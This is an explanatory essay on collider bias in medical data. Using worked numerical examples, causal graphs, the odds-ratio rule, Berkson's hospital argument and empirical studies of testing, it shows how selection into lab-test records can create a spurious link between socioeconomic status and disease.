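# Selection on the outcome as collider bias: how entry into a dataset links social class to diagnosis

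## The example of patients with lab tests, and the terms it needs

Collider bias is a distortion in the relation between two variables. It arises when both variables influence a third and an analysis includes only cases with one particular value of that third variable. In medical data, the third variable is often presence in the dataset. Hospital records cover people who sought care or had a test, and a person's health and financial means both affect whether that happens. Epidemiologists have long treated collider bias as a threat to research on the causes of disease. It also affects machine learning, because a model trained on such records can learn a link between social class and illness that does not exist in the general population.

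Anthis and Veitch (2023) give a medical example in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. A model uses lab work to detect a disease, and doctors use the result to decide whether to prescribe a drug. People with the disease are presumably more likely to have had lab work, since many of them feel unwell. Higher socioeconomic status, of either the patient or the hospital, may also make lab work more likely. The developers have lab results only for people who were tested, so they train the model on those people.

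In this example, class does not cause the disease, the disease does not change anyone's class, and nothing else causes both. A survey of everybody would therefore show the same share of ill people among rich and poor. Among people with lab work, the shares can differ. Suppose well-off people often have blood taken at a routine check-up, while poor people mostly have it taken when something is wrong. Poor patients in the records will then be ill more often than well-off ones. This link between class and illness comes from how people got into the records. It is real within those records, so a larger dataset of the same kind would only measure it more precisely.

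Real diseases are rarely unrelated to social class. For instance, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, mention the hypothesis that low socioeconomic status raises the risk of gout. Anthis and Veitch assume that class has no such effect, which makes the example artificial but means that any association between class and disease in the records must come from selection.

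### The causal graph

The example has four variables. The protected attribute, A, is a trait on which predictions should not improperly depend, here socioeconomic status (high or low). The label, Y, is what the model is meant to predict, and it is 1 if the person has the disease and 0 if not. The features, X, are the model's inputs, here lab results. The selection variable, S, is 1 if a person is in the dataset and 0 if not, and the people with S = 1 make up the selected data. The whole population is everyone on whom doctors may use the model. It can include many people who would never have entered the dataset, for example if a clinic starts to test every patient who walks in.

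A causal graph shows such variables as points and joins them with arrows. In the glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), an arrow from one variable to another means that the first has a causal effect on the second: if the first had been different, the probability or average value of the second would have been different too. A missing arrow is also an assumption, that the first variable has no direct effect on the second. The graph can't be worked out from the data alone, because it represents what the people who drew it believe about how the data came about.

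The lab-test graph has arrows from A to S and from Y to S, because class and illness both affect who gets a test. No arrow runs between A and Y. X and Y are connected, most naturally by an arrow from Y to X, since a disease changes a patient's blood values. Anthis and Veitch leave this direction open so that the graph also covers cases in which the features cause the label. Another arrow runs from A to a part of X. Anthis and Veitch call the whole structure selection on the label.

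Class may affect only a part of X. Some lab values may depend on class and have nothing to do with the disease, such as a vitamin level that reflects diet. Others, such as an enzyme that rises with the disease, may not depend on class at all. Anthis and Veitch assume that every feature is of one kind or the other. They then call the association between A and Y purely spurious, by which they mean that neither affects the other and that the features A affects give no further information about Y once A is known. The vitamin level might help a model guess a patient's class, but if the class is already known, it doesn't help predict the disease.

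Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed while examining the others. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, count both adjusting for a variable in a statistical model and restricting an analysis to people who share a value of it as conditioning. An analysis of lab records is restricted in this way because everyone in the file has S = 1. No analyst needs to have chosen this restriction, and the file probably has no column for S, since every row would have the same value. Weiskopf and colleagues note that health records in general have this problem. A person who has never used healthcare has no chart, so a study of charts selects on healthcare use even if the researchers don't think of it that way. The same applies to dental records, where Bashir and colleagues note that attending a clinic and having a recorded gum examination may depend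 both on oral health and on socioeconomic position.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Conditioning is a common way to correct bias in statistics, so the effect of conditioning on S can be surprising. Conditioning on a variable can remove a misleading association, hide a real effect or create an association where none existed, depending on the variable's position in the graph.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of income, which affects both diet and exercise. People who exercise little may also eat less healthily, although neither habit causes the other. If income is the only common cause of the two habits, the association between them disappears among people with the same income.

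A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, exercise lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces the risk of a heart attack. An analyst who compares only people with equal cholesterol leaves out this part of the benefit of exercise, so exercise looks less useful than it is.

A collider is a variable that two other variables both cause, so in the graph two arrows run into it. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. If someone hears the bell and sees tails on the first coin, they know the second shows heads. If the first shows heads, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails. The coins become associated because the listener considers only tosses that ring the bell, which excludes two tails. In the lab example, the healthy poor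 are the most likely to be missing from the data, because they have neither reason for a test.

An analyst risks bias by ignoring a confounder or by conditioning on a collider, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer.

### Open and blocked paths

Later arguments need these ideas in a slightly more general form. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path can carry an association between its two ends, and a blocked path cannot. The rules, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* sets out, concern the variables in the middle:

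- A common cause, or a link in a causal chain, leaves the path open until an analysis conditions on it. Conditioning blocks the path.
- A collider blocks the path until an analysis conditions on it, or on something that it causes. Conditioning opens the path.

One block is enough to close a path, and two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. An open path is guaranteed to produce an association only under a further assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly.

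Selecting patients on something that a collider causes can also bias a study. Weiskopf and colleagues imagine a study in which a visit to a rheumatology clinic is the collider. The researchers don't restrict the study to the clinic's patients, but they require a joint-fluid test to confirm each case of gout. Rheumatologists perform that test far more often than family doctors do, so the requirement selects mostly clinic patients and introduces the bias anyway.

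The discussion below relies mainly on two paths in the lab-test graph. The first is A → S ← Y. In the whole population, the collider S blocks this path, and class and disease are independent. In the selected data, S is fixed at 1, which opens the path, and class and disease become associated.

The second path runs through the disease to the lab values that class does not affect: A → S ← Y → X. This path is also open in the selected data, so class is associated even with an enzyme it does not affect. Conditioning on Y blocks the path, because Y has an arrow out to S and so is not a collider here. Among the ill people in the dataset, rich and poor therefore have the same distribution of that enzyme, and the same holds among the healthy. This is why the fairness criterion called equalized odds fits the lab example.

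### Base rates, odds and error rates

The base rate is the share of a group that has the disease, or P(Y = 1 | A = a) for the group with A = a. The odds of disease are the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy people. If one person in five is ill, the base rate is 20 percent and the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, and a value of 1 means no association.

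Odds are convenient here because selection multiplies them by a fixed factor. If the ill members of a group are three times as likely to enter a dataset as its healthy members, the group's odds of disease are three times as high in the dataset as in the full group. The percentage who are ill also rises, but by a factor that depends on how common the disease is in the group.

Two further rates describe the performance of a model that outputs a yes or a no. The true positive rate is the share of ill people the model flags as ill, P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1), where f(X) is the prediction. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags as ill, P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 0). Each rate is calculated within only one group, the ill or the healthy, so neither changes merely because a dataset holds more ill people than it should. Equalized odds is a condition on these two rates, not on the odds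 of disease.

### Two things called selection bias

Researchers use the term selection bias for two different faults: a sample can contain groups in the wrong proportions, such as too many ill people or too few poor ones, or the relation between variables can change within the sample. Igelström and colleagues trace the first usage to descriptive epidemiology and the second to causal inference. Munafò and colleagues observe that people readily accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but often assume that it has little effect on associations.

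Weiskopf and colleagues use an invented hospital to illustrate both faults. In a random sample of 10,000 patients, rheumatoid arthritis is as common in people with gout as in people without it, a risk ratio of 1.0. Some students then look only at the 1,427 patients who attend the rheumatology clinic. Either disease can lead a person to attend, so attendance is a collider, and the risk ratio falls to 0.11, as if gout protected people against rheumatoid arthritis. The smaller sample does not explain the change, since a random sample of 1,427 patients would probably have shown no such effect.

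Now suppose that the students use records from a monthly clinic for everyone with confirmed or suspected arthritis. The share of gout patients who have arthritis rises from 0.01 to 0.50, which is far too high for the hospital as a whole. But the share rises just as much among patients without gout, so the risk ratio is still correct at 1.0.

Wrong proportions can sometimes bias an estimate. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) stresses that some selection bias involves no collider, and Bashir and colleagues give an example. If smoking damages the gums more in people with poor oral hygiene, a study of regular dental patients will include few such people and will underestimate the average effect of smoking in the wider public. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, distinguish estimates that are wrong even for the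 people in the sample from those that are wrong only for people outside it. The smoking estimate is right for the dental patients, but the estimate that gout is protective is wrong even for the clinic's patients, because gout protects none of them.

The monthly arthritis clinic corresponds to the lab-test graph without the arrow from A to S. If illness brought people to the lab and class made no difference, the odds of disease in the records would be too high by the same factor among rich and poor. The factor would cancel in the odds ratio, so selection on disease alone would create no link between class and disease. This case follows from a general formula for the odds ratio after selection, which Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) derive in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. They also show that, unlike the odds ratio, the risk ratio can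 shift even when only the outcome affects entry, if the two variables were already related.

Medical researchers rely on the same fact in case-control studies, which deliberately recruit more ill people than a random sample would contain and can still recover the odds ratio. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* warns that bias can arise when the exposure under study also affects who takes part. Its example is research on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, where socioeconomic status is the suspected source of bias.

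## How inclusion in a dataset creates a link between class and disease

An imaginary town has 100,000 people, half of high socioeconomic status and half of low. In each class, one person in ten has the disease. People of high status have an 80 percent chance of getting a lab test if they are ill and a 30 percent chance if they are healthy. For people of low status, the chances are 60 percent if ill and 10 percent if healthy.

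| Group | People | Chance of a test | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status, ill | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| High status, healthy | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 31,500 |
| Low status, ill | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Low status, healthy | 45,000 | 10% | 4,500 | 40,500 |

The dataset contains the 25,000 people who were tested. Of the 17,500 high-status people in it, 4,000 (22.9 percent) are ill, compared with 3,000 (40 percent) of the 7,500 low-status people. Someone with only these records would think the disease was almost twice as common among low-status people.

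The gap comes mainly from healthy people. Three times as many of them enter the dataset from the high-status half of the town as from the low-status half, while the number of ill people who enter is only a third higher. The extra healthy people lower the share of high-status patients who are ill.

Among people without a test, 3.1 percent of the high-status group and 4.7 percent of the low-status group are ill. The low-status group therefore has the higher rate of illness among both the tested and the untested, although 10 percent of each group is ill in the town as a whole. The overall rates are equal because 35 percent of high-status people have a test, against 15 percent of low-status people, and illness is much more common among the tested. Tested people therefore make up a larger share of the high-status group, which raises its overall rate to that of the low-status group.

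### The odds-ratio rule

Let s followed by two digits be the chance that a person with a given status and health enters the dataset. The first digit is 1 for high status and 0 for low, and the second is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Here s11 = 0.8, s10 = 0.3, s01 = 0.6 and s00 = 0.1.

The odds of disease among tested high-status people are the number of ill people times s11, divided by the number of healthy people times s10. That equals the group's odds in the town multiplied by s11/s10. In the same way, selection multiplies the low-status odds by s01/s00. Dividing the first result by the second gives the rule:

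odds ratio among the tested = odds ratio in the population × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

In the town the population odds ratio is 1, so the odds ratio among the tested is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Counting directly gives the same result. The odds are 4,000/13,500 = 0.30 for high status and 3,000/4,500 = 0.67 for low status, a ratio of 0.44.

Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of the rule and call it well known. Gkatzionis and colleagues trace the idea behind it to work from 1977.

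The selection factor does not depend on the base rate. If 1 percent of each class had the disease and testing stayed the same, 2.6 percent of tested high-status people and 5.7 percent of tested low-status people would be ill. The gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 3, but the odds ratio would still be 0.44. Multiplying all four chances of selection by the same number also leaves the odds ratio unchanged, so the bias stays the same if a hospital keeps a random half of its lab records.

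The rule also applies to diseases that vary with class in the population. If the population odds ratio were 2.25, with the disease more common among the rich, this pattern of testing would hide the difference, since 2.25 × 0.44 is about 1. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, point out that when the two causes are already associated, the selection factor alone determines the bias only on the odds-ratio scale. The bias in the risk ratio or in the difference between percentages then also depends on other quantities.

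Gkatzionis and colleagues write the same rule with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. They model the logarithm of the chance of entry as the sum of a baseline, a term for the exposure, a term for the outcome, and an interaction term for people who have both. The bias in the log odds ratio equals the interaction term, which in the town is the logarithm of 0.44, or about −0.81. For a continuous outcome, such as a blood value, with normally distributed errors, the bias in the regression slope is the interaction term times the error variance.

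### When no link arises, and when it reverses

The selection factor also equals (s11/s01) divided by (s10/s00). The first ratio compares the chance of being tested for high-status and low-status people who are ill, and the second does the same for healthy people. The table gives both ratios for three patterns of testing, with a base rate of 10 percent in each class.

| Chance of a test: high ill, high healthy, low ill, low healthy | High-to-low ratio among the ill | High-to-low ratio among the healthy | Share ill among the tested: high, low | Odds ratio among the tested |
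|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30%, 60%, 10% | 1.33 | 3 | 22.9%, 40.0% | 0.44 |
| 80%, 30%, 40%, 15% | 2 | 2 | 22.9%, 22.9% | 1 |
| 90%, 12%, 45%, 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 45.5%, 33.3% | 1.67 |

In the second pattern, high status doubles the chance of a test for both ill and healthy people. Illness multiplies the chance by 2.67 at either status. The two effects multiply, so the chance rises from 15 percent for healthy people of low status to 80 percent for ill people of high status. The dataset still has far too many ill people and too many rich ones, but class and disease are unrelated in it.

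Here the path through the collider S is open but carries no association, so faithfulness fails. In *A Theorem at the Core of Colliding Bias*, Shahar and Shahar (2017) prove that two independent causes stay independent at a given value of their common effect if and only if neither cause changes the other's effect, measured as a ratio, on the probability of that value.

Status and illness are linked among the untested people in the second pattern, where 3.1 percent of the high-status group and 7.3 percent of the low-status group are ill. This is because high status cuts the chance of going without a test from 60 to 20 percent among the ill, but only from 85 to 70 percent among the healthy. Shahar and Shahar prove that when a collider has only two values and both causes affect it, a link that is absent among the tested must be present among the untested. With three values, such as a test at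 a hospital, a test at a family doctor's and no test, the link can be absent from all three groups, and they construct such a case.

The third pattern could arise if doctors order an expensive test for almost every ill patient who can pay and seldom test healthy people of either class. Among the people tested, those of high status are then more likely to be ill than those of low status.

The direction of the link depends on whether high status raises the chance of a test by a larger factor among the healthy or the ill. If the factor is larger among the healthy, the link between high status and disease is negative, and rich patients in the records look healthier than poor ones. If it is larger among the ill, the link is positive. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of British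 testing in early 2020 that gives a negative link. Health workers could get a test whatever their symptoms, but other people could get one only if they were ill enough to need a hospital. Health workers in the test data would therefore seem to have milder disease than everyone else, even if their work exposed them to more of the virus.

### Why effects that add give a negative link

In the first pattern, high status raises the chance of a test by 20 percentage points among both the ill (from 60 to 80 percent) and the healthy (from 10 to 30 percent). The rule depends on ratios, and the same increase triples the chance among the healthy but raises it by only a third among the ill.

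This holds whenever two positive effects add. Let b be the chance of a test for healthy low-status people, and suppose high status adds c and illness adds d. Then:

- s11 × s00 = (b + c + d) × b = b² + bc + bd
- s10 × s01 = (b + c) × (b + d) = b² + bc + bd + cd

The second product is larger by cd, which is positive because both effects are positive. The selection factor is therefore below 1, so if class and disease are independent in the population, they are negatively linked among the people tested. In the town, cd is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is the difference between 0.18 and 0.08.

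Jiang and Ding prove this result and a similar one for logistic regression, a common model in which effects add on the log-odds scale. An analyst who models entry into a dataset by logistic regression, with positive effects of class and illness and no interaction between them, has therefore assumed a negative bias. The bias is positive if the two effects have opposite signs, which could happen if a free screening programme drew in more poor people than rich ones.

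The link can stay negative even if high status raises the chance of being tested by more percentage points among the ill than among the healthy. Suppose the clinic tests 90 percent of ill high-status people instead of 80 percent. High status now adds 30 points among the ill and 20 among the healthy, but the odds ratio among the tested rises only from 0.44 to 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowing how the two effects combine as ratios is more useful for working out the sign of the bias than knowing how they combine in percentage points or odds.

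Knowing the direction of selection bias can be useful even when its size is unknown. Jiang and Ding discuss a study of sudden infant death syndrome that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between the syndrome and mothers' reported use of antibiotics during pregnancy. If antibiotic use and infant death both made a family more likely to be in the study, and did not reinforce each other, selection can only have lowered the odds ratio. The true figure would then be at least 1.42, apart from sampling error. This conclusion depends on the assumption about how families entered the study, which nobody can confirm from the study's data.

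### How large the bias can be

The size of the bias depends heavily on how many people enter a dataset for neither reason. Nguyen and colleagues adapt an example in which half of the 100 guests at a party eat tainted food and 10 have flu, 5 of whom ate the food. If each cause always brings on a fever and nothing else does, 5 of the 50 feverish guests who ate the food have flu, as do all 5 who didn't eat it. Among feverish guests, the odds ratio between tainted food and flu is then 0, the most extreme negative link possible. If a fifth of the guests with neither flu nor tainted food also develop a fever, the odds ratio rises to 0.2.

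Healthy low-status people with a lab test have the same role in the town. If the clinic tested none of them, every low-status person in the records would be ill. If it tests 10 percent of them, the odds ratio is 0.44, and at 22.5 percent the ratio reaches 1 and the link disappears. A dataset's bias can therefore change greatly when a clinic changes its policy on routine check-ups, even if it treats ill patients as before.

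Knowing why people get tested can also help predict the direction of the link between class and disease. In *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning*, VanderWeele and Robins (2007) add sufficient causes to the causal graph. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce an effect. In the lab example, one such set might be severe symptoms alone, and another might be good insurance together with a yearly check-up. VanderWeele and Robins show that some knowledge of these sets can determine whether two causes are positively or negatively associated once an analysis conditions on their common effect.

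Greenland compared collider bias with ordinary confounding in *Quantifying biases in causal models* (2003), using simple causal models. The results suggest that stratifying on a variable that exposure and disease both affect may often produce about as much bias as ignoring a common cause.

The bias is weaker for variables that affect entry only indirectly. Munafò and colleagues simulated a study that recruits about 500,000 of 9 million people. A trait and an outcome influenced participation, and a genetic score was correlated with the trait but not with the outcome. Even with the strongest influences they tried, selection created a slope of only −0.008 standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the score. But the sample was so large that the confidence intervals in all 100 simulated studies excluded the true value of zero.

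They also compared a British birth cohort with a smaller group of its mothers and children, whom researchers had picked because DNA samples were available from several dates. Smokers were less likely to be in the smaller group, and mothers with a degree were more likely. These opposite effects should usually raise the odds ratio between smoking and education, which did rise from 0.45 in the cohort to 0.61 in the smaller group. The odds ratio between a genetic score for smoking and a degree also rose, from 1.01 to 1.20. This second rise is weaker evidence, because the score was only slightly related to smoking and did not predict who was in the smaller group. That analysis included 791 mothers, so chance could account for much of the rise.

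### Berkson's hospital argument

Collider bias in medical records is often called Berkson's bias, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson. His paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) criticised the habit of treating a two-by-two table of patients like the result of an experiment. Laboratory researchers divide animals into groups before anything happens to them, whereas an investigator sorts hospital patients after the events that led to their admission.

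The example concerned diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and Nguyen and colleagues rework some of its numbers. In a population of 10 million, 3 percent of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. The hospital admits 0.41 percent of people with neither disease, 0.45 percent of those with cholecystitis only, 0.56 percent of those with diabetes only and 0.93 percent of those with both. If the two diseases' effects on admission multiplied, the last figure would be about 0.61 percent. People with both diseases are therefore overrepresented in the hospital, and the odds ratio between the diseases is 1.50 there instead of 1. A doctor could mistake this for evidence that gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes.

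The argument mattered because much of the early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from comparisons between hospital patients. In December 1954, Kraus, in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association*, warned against distrusting such data too much. He accepted the argument for two diseases that both bring people to hospital, though he noted that nobody had tested the assumption that having both makes admission more likely. He argued that smoking is different because smokers go to hospital for an illness, not for smoking. In his example, 60 percent of people smoke, whether or not they have lung cancer. If hospitals admit half of the people with lung cancer and 0.5 percent of everyone else, 60 percent of the patients in each group are smokers and no false link appears. He thought the same held for occupation, diet and physical activity.

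Kraus's defence is sound if the trait has no effect on admission, since people with high and low values of it are then equally likely to enter the dataset. But he compared smokers with non-smokers "of comparable age and economic status", and so left out economic status, the trait that matters in the lab example. Poverty is not a disease either, but it can determine whether someone with a given illness sees a doctor. Occupation is a doubtful entry on his list because it is correlated with income.

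Other researchers also used the argument. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls working with the physician Willem van der Linden at the end of the 1950s on a claim, based on autopsies, that hardened arteries and cancer rarely occur together. The two showed with a simple numerical example that different risks of death could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

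Evidence from real patients took much longer. Sackett (1979) remarks in *Bias in Analytic Research* that people had often cited the bias for some thirty years without demonstrating it, and quotes a 1974 review that described its practical importance as unproven. Roberts, Spitzer, Sackett and colleagues demonstrated the bias with household surveys in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*. People in the surveys reported their illnesses and recent hospital stays, so the researchers could compare 2,784 people from the general population with the 257 of them who had been in hospital in the previous six months.

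Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement were almost unrelated in the population, with an odds ratio of 1.06, but among the hospital patients the odds ratio was 4.06. The increase follows from the odds-ratio rule, because 29 percent of people with both conditions had been in hospital, compared with 7 to 10 percent of people with one or neither. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio fell from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 among the hospital patients.

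These examples show that the bias can go in either direction, but they give poor estimates of its size because only 5 hospital patients had both conditions in the first comparison and only 1 in the second. One more such patient in the second comparison would have doubled the 0.37.

By then, as Morabia and Abel (2002) describe, epidemiologists had turned objections that Berkson and the statistician R. A. Fisher raised against their findings into core concepts of epidemiology, selection bias and confounding.

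### Why case-control studies keep the odds ratio

Case-control studies compare how common an exposure is among people who have a disease (cases) and people who do not (controls). They can recover the odds ratio even though they select participants by whether they have the disease.

Suppose that 10 percent of high-status people and 20 percent of low-status people in a town have a disease, which is an odds ratio of 0.44. Researchers recruit every ill person and one healthy person in ten, regardless of class. From 50,000 people of each class, they get 5,000 ill and 4,500 healthy people of high status, and 10,000 ill and 4,000 healthy people of low status. The odds of illness in the study are 1.11 for high-status people and 2.5 for low-status people, so the odds ratio is still 0.44. The selection factor in the rule is 1 because s11 equals s01 and s10 equals s00. The risk ratio, however, changes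 from 0.5 in the town to 0.74 in the study, where 53 percent of high-status people and 71 percent of low-status people are ill.

This protection depends on how the researchers find their controls. Jiang and Ding cite the standard advice that the choice of controls should not depend on exposure. If 12 percent of healthy high-status people agreed to take part but only 8 percent of healthy low-status people did, the selection factor would be 0.67, and a disease unrelated to class would seem more common among low-status people. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) classifies the bias from badly chosen controls, like other selection bias, as conditioning on a common effect.

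Drawing controls from hospital patients can cause this problem even when people don't differ in their willingness to take part. In another of Kraus's examples, smoking is linked to lung cancer, with 133 cases per 100,000 smokers and 50 per 100,000 non-smokers. The researchers take their controls from hospital patients with other diseases, but smoking also causes some of those diseases, so the pool of possible controls includes 1.4 percent of smokers without lung cancer and only 0.5 percent of such non-smokers. About 80 percent of the cases smoke, but so do about 81 percent of the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.95 instead of the true 2.67.

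In a case-control study, researchers can try to recruit rich and poor controls at the same rate, but no one sets the rates at which rich and poor people enter a file of lab results.

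## Who gets into medical datasets: the evidence

A person ends up in a dataset of lab results after several steps. They seek care and find a way to pay for it, a doctor orders a test, someone records the result, and researchers don't exclude them from the dataset. Illness and class can each affect any of these steps.

The chance of entering the dataset is the product of the chances of passing each step, calculated among the people who reach it. The selection factor from the odds-ratio rule is likewise the product of one factor per step. Suppose that in the town, all ill high-status people see a doctor, along with 60 percent of healthy high-status people, 75 percent of ill low-status people and 20 percent of healthy low-status people. Doctors then test 80 percent of their ill patients and 50 percent of their healthy ones, whatever their class. These figures reproduce the town's testing chances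 of 80, 30, 60 and 10 percent. Because class doesn't affect whom the doctors test, their step has a factor of 1, and the whole factor of 0.44 comes from who sees a doctor.

A study of one step of entry into a dataset can therefore find no class difference even though the resulting dataset is badly biased. To work out the direction of the bias, researchers need to know the relative chances of entry for all four combinations of class and illness, not just that class and illness each affect entry. Very few studies measure these chances.

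### Seeking care and paying for it

Weiskopf and colleagues apply the collider argument to class, using gout as an example. Low socioeconomic status makes care harder to get, and gout gives people a reason to need it, so they conclude that the odds ratio between low status and gout will be higher in health records than in a random sample of the population. This is correct if the two effects on the chance of getting care add, but the bias would reverse if money made a larger proportional difference to that chance for people with gout than for people without it. They base the example on a causal graph and give no measured rates of healthcare use.

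Surveys show how rates of healthcare use differ by class. *Socioeconomic inequalities in healthcare utilisation in Indonesia* reports that 4.7% of people in the two highest income groups had used secondary outpatient care, mostly from specialists, compared with 1.4% in the two lowest.

The gap was much smaller in primary care, at 16.3 against 12.9. Across all outpatient care, an index that compares the top of the income ranking with the bottom was 1.80 after adjustment for age and sex, and 2.15 after further adjustment for self-reported health. Poorer people presumably report worse health, which leads them to use more care and hides part of the effect of income.

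This is good evidence that class affects entry at a given level of health. But a single adjusted figure averages the effect of income over ill and healthy people, so we cannot infer the direction of the bias from it.

High status doesn't raise the use of care everywhere. *Keep it simple* reports that in England, where seeing a family doctor is free, primary care for patients from the most deprived tenth of areas cost 1.50 times as much as for those from the least deprived tenth. The ratio was still 1.15 after adjustment for detailed records of their illnesses. If deprivation and illness both bring people to the doctor and their effects add, the records will make deprived patients look healthier, relative to well-off ones, than they are. Costs are an imperfect guide, though, because they measure how much care patients use, not whether they appear in the records at all.

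Insurance explains only part of the class difference in testing. *Association between socioeconomic context and getting preventive screenings among Brazilian women* reports that women aged 50 and older who lived in deprived areas were less likely to have had blood glucose and cholesterol tests, whether or not they had private insurance. It also cites American research in which people without health insurance had a 24 percent lower rate of cholesterol testing. *Decomposing socioeconomic inequality in blood pressure and blood glucose testing* measured inequality in four districts of the Indian state of Kerala with a concentration index, which is 0 if testing is equally common at all levels of wealth and positive if it is more common among richer households. The index for blood glucose testing was 0.083 overall and ranged from 0.056 to 0.110 across the districts.

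Doctors order many glucose and cholesterol tests for people who feel well, so these gaps probably reflect the behaviour of healthy people more than that of ill people. If money matters less once someone has symptoms, we would see the same pattern as in the town. This is a guess, because none of the three findings separates ill people from healthy ones.

### Having a test ordered

Sicker patients have many more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals. Anaesthetists grade patients by general health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had lab results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who requires a minimum number of lab results will select sicker patients.

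A doctor's decision to order a test can be more informative than the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 kinds of lab test among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count. After adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of dying within about three years were 1.45 times those of the other patients. Survival was lower among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. (85.4 percent) than among those with an abnormally low count (93.0 percent) or an abnormally high count (91.4 percent) at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is ill.

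For 233 of the 272 tests, the mere presence of an order predicted survival. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22, some of which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. If well-off people have more check-ups, high status raises the chance of such a test while poor health lowers it. Unless the two effects interact, well-off people would then look sicker in the records than they are. The direction of collider bias could therefore differ between tests in the same hospital's database.

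Agniel and colleagues compared patients with other patients at the same hospitals, so their results don't cover people who never went there. They also measured death rather than the diseases the tests detect, and they did not break the results down by social class.

Class is often missing from such data. *Variation in laboratory testing for patients with long-term conditions* (Jones, Patel and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 27 million tests of 933,907 people in British primary care who had high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease. People with more of these conditions had more tests. Deprivation data were missing for about half of the patients, mainly because the researchers could link records to these data only at practices in England that had not opted out.

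They also found that whether a patient is tested can depend heavily on the patient's practice. When they ranked practices by how often each ordered a test of long-term blood sugar for patients who had only kidney disease, the practice at the 90th percentile ordered it 27 times as often as the practice at the 10th. Such differences would bias the relation between class and disease if rich and poor patients attended different practices.

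Testing can also be fairly equal. *Patterns of X-Linked Retinitis Pigmentosa Genetic Testing in England* covers tests for an inherited eye disease between 2004 and 2024. In each fifth of areas ranked by deprivation, the number of people tested was within 17 percent of the national average. Because the disease is inherited, it is presumably about as common in every fifth, so people who have it seem to get tested at similar rates. However, specialist testing for a rare disease is a poor guide to ordinary blood work.

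The most careful comparison of test orders concerns race. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) uses records of about 878,000 emergency visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan. At the Boston hospital, 69.6 percent of White patients and 60.5 percent of Black patients had a complete blood count. White patients were older on average, and nurses had rated their cases as more urgent, so the researchers paired each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency rating.

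Matching reduced the gap from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients also remained slightly more likely to have a blood culture, which doctors use to look for serious infection (10.3 against 9.5 percent). But Black patients were more likely to be tested for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases (19.3 against 17.2 percent). The Michigan hospital showed similar patterns.

These differences are small and concern only one step, since everyone in the study had already reached an emergency department. The urgency rating is only a rough measure of illness, although the results were similar without it. Race and class overlap in the United States, but Chang and colleagues did not compare patients by income or insurance, so the study can't show how much of the difference is due to class.

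### Having the result recorded

A test or diagnosis affects a dataset only if it reaches the records that researchers use. Weiskopf and colleagues point out that specialists are more likely than other doctors to enter the correct diagnosis code. Finding gout patients by diagnosis code can therefore select for people seen at a rheumatology clinic, just as requiring a joint-fluid test does.

Class can affect how complete a record is. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people of lower socioeconomic status were more likely to seek care at several institutions. Each institution then holds only part of their history. If a poor patient had the relevant test at another hospital, researchers who use only one hospital's data will treat it as missing.

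### Researchers' exclusion rules

Researchers control the last step into a dataset, and many do not examine its effects. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review of 107 tools that predict risk from health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

Equiflow is a software package that shows how a group of patients changes with each exclusion. Ellen and colleagues demonstrate it with an imagined study of heart damage in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They start with 126,750 patients from intensive care units at more than 200 American hospitals. Excluding people with known heart disease and then everyone without sepsis reduces the group to 17,161. Only 1,094 of these have a result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so requiring one removes 94 percent of them.

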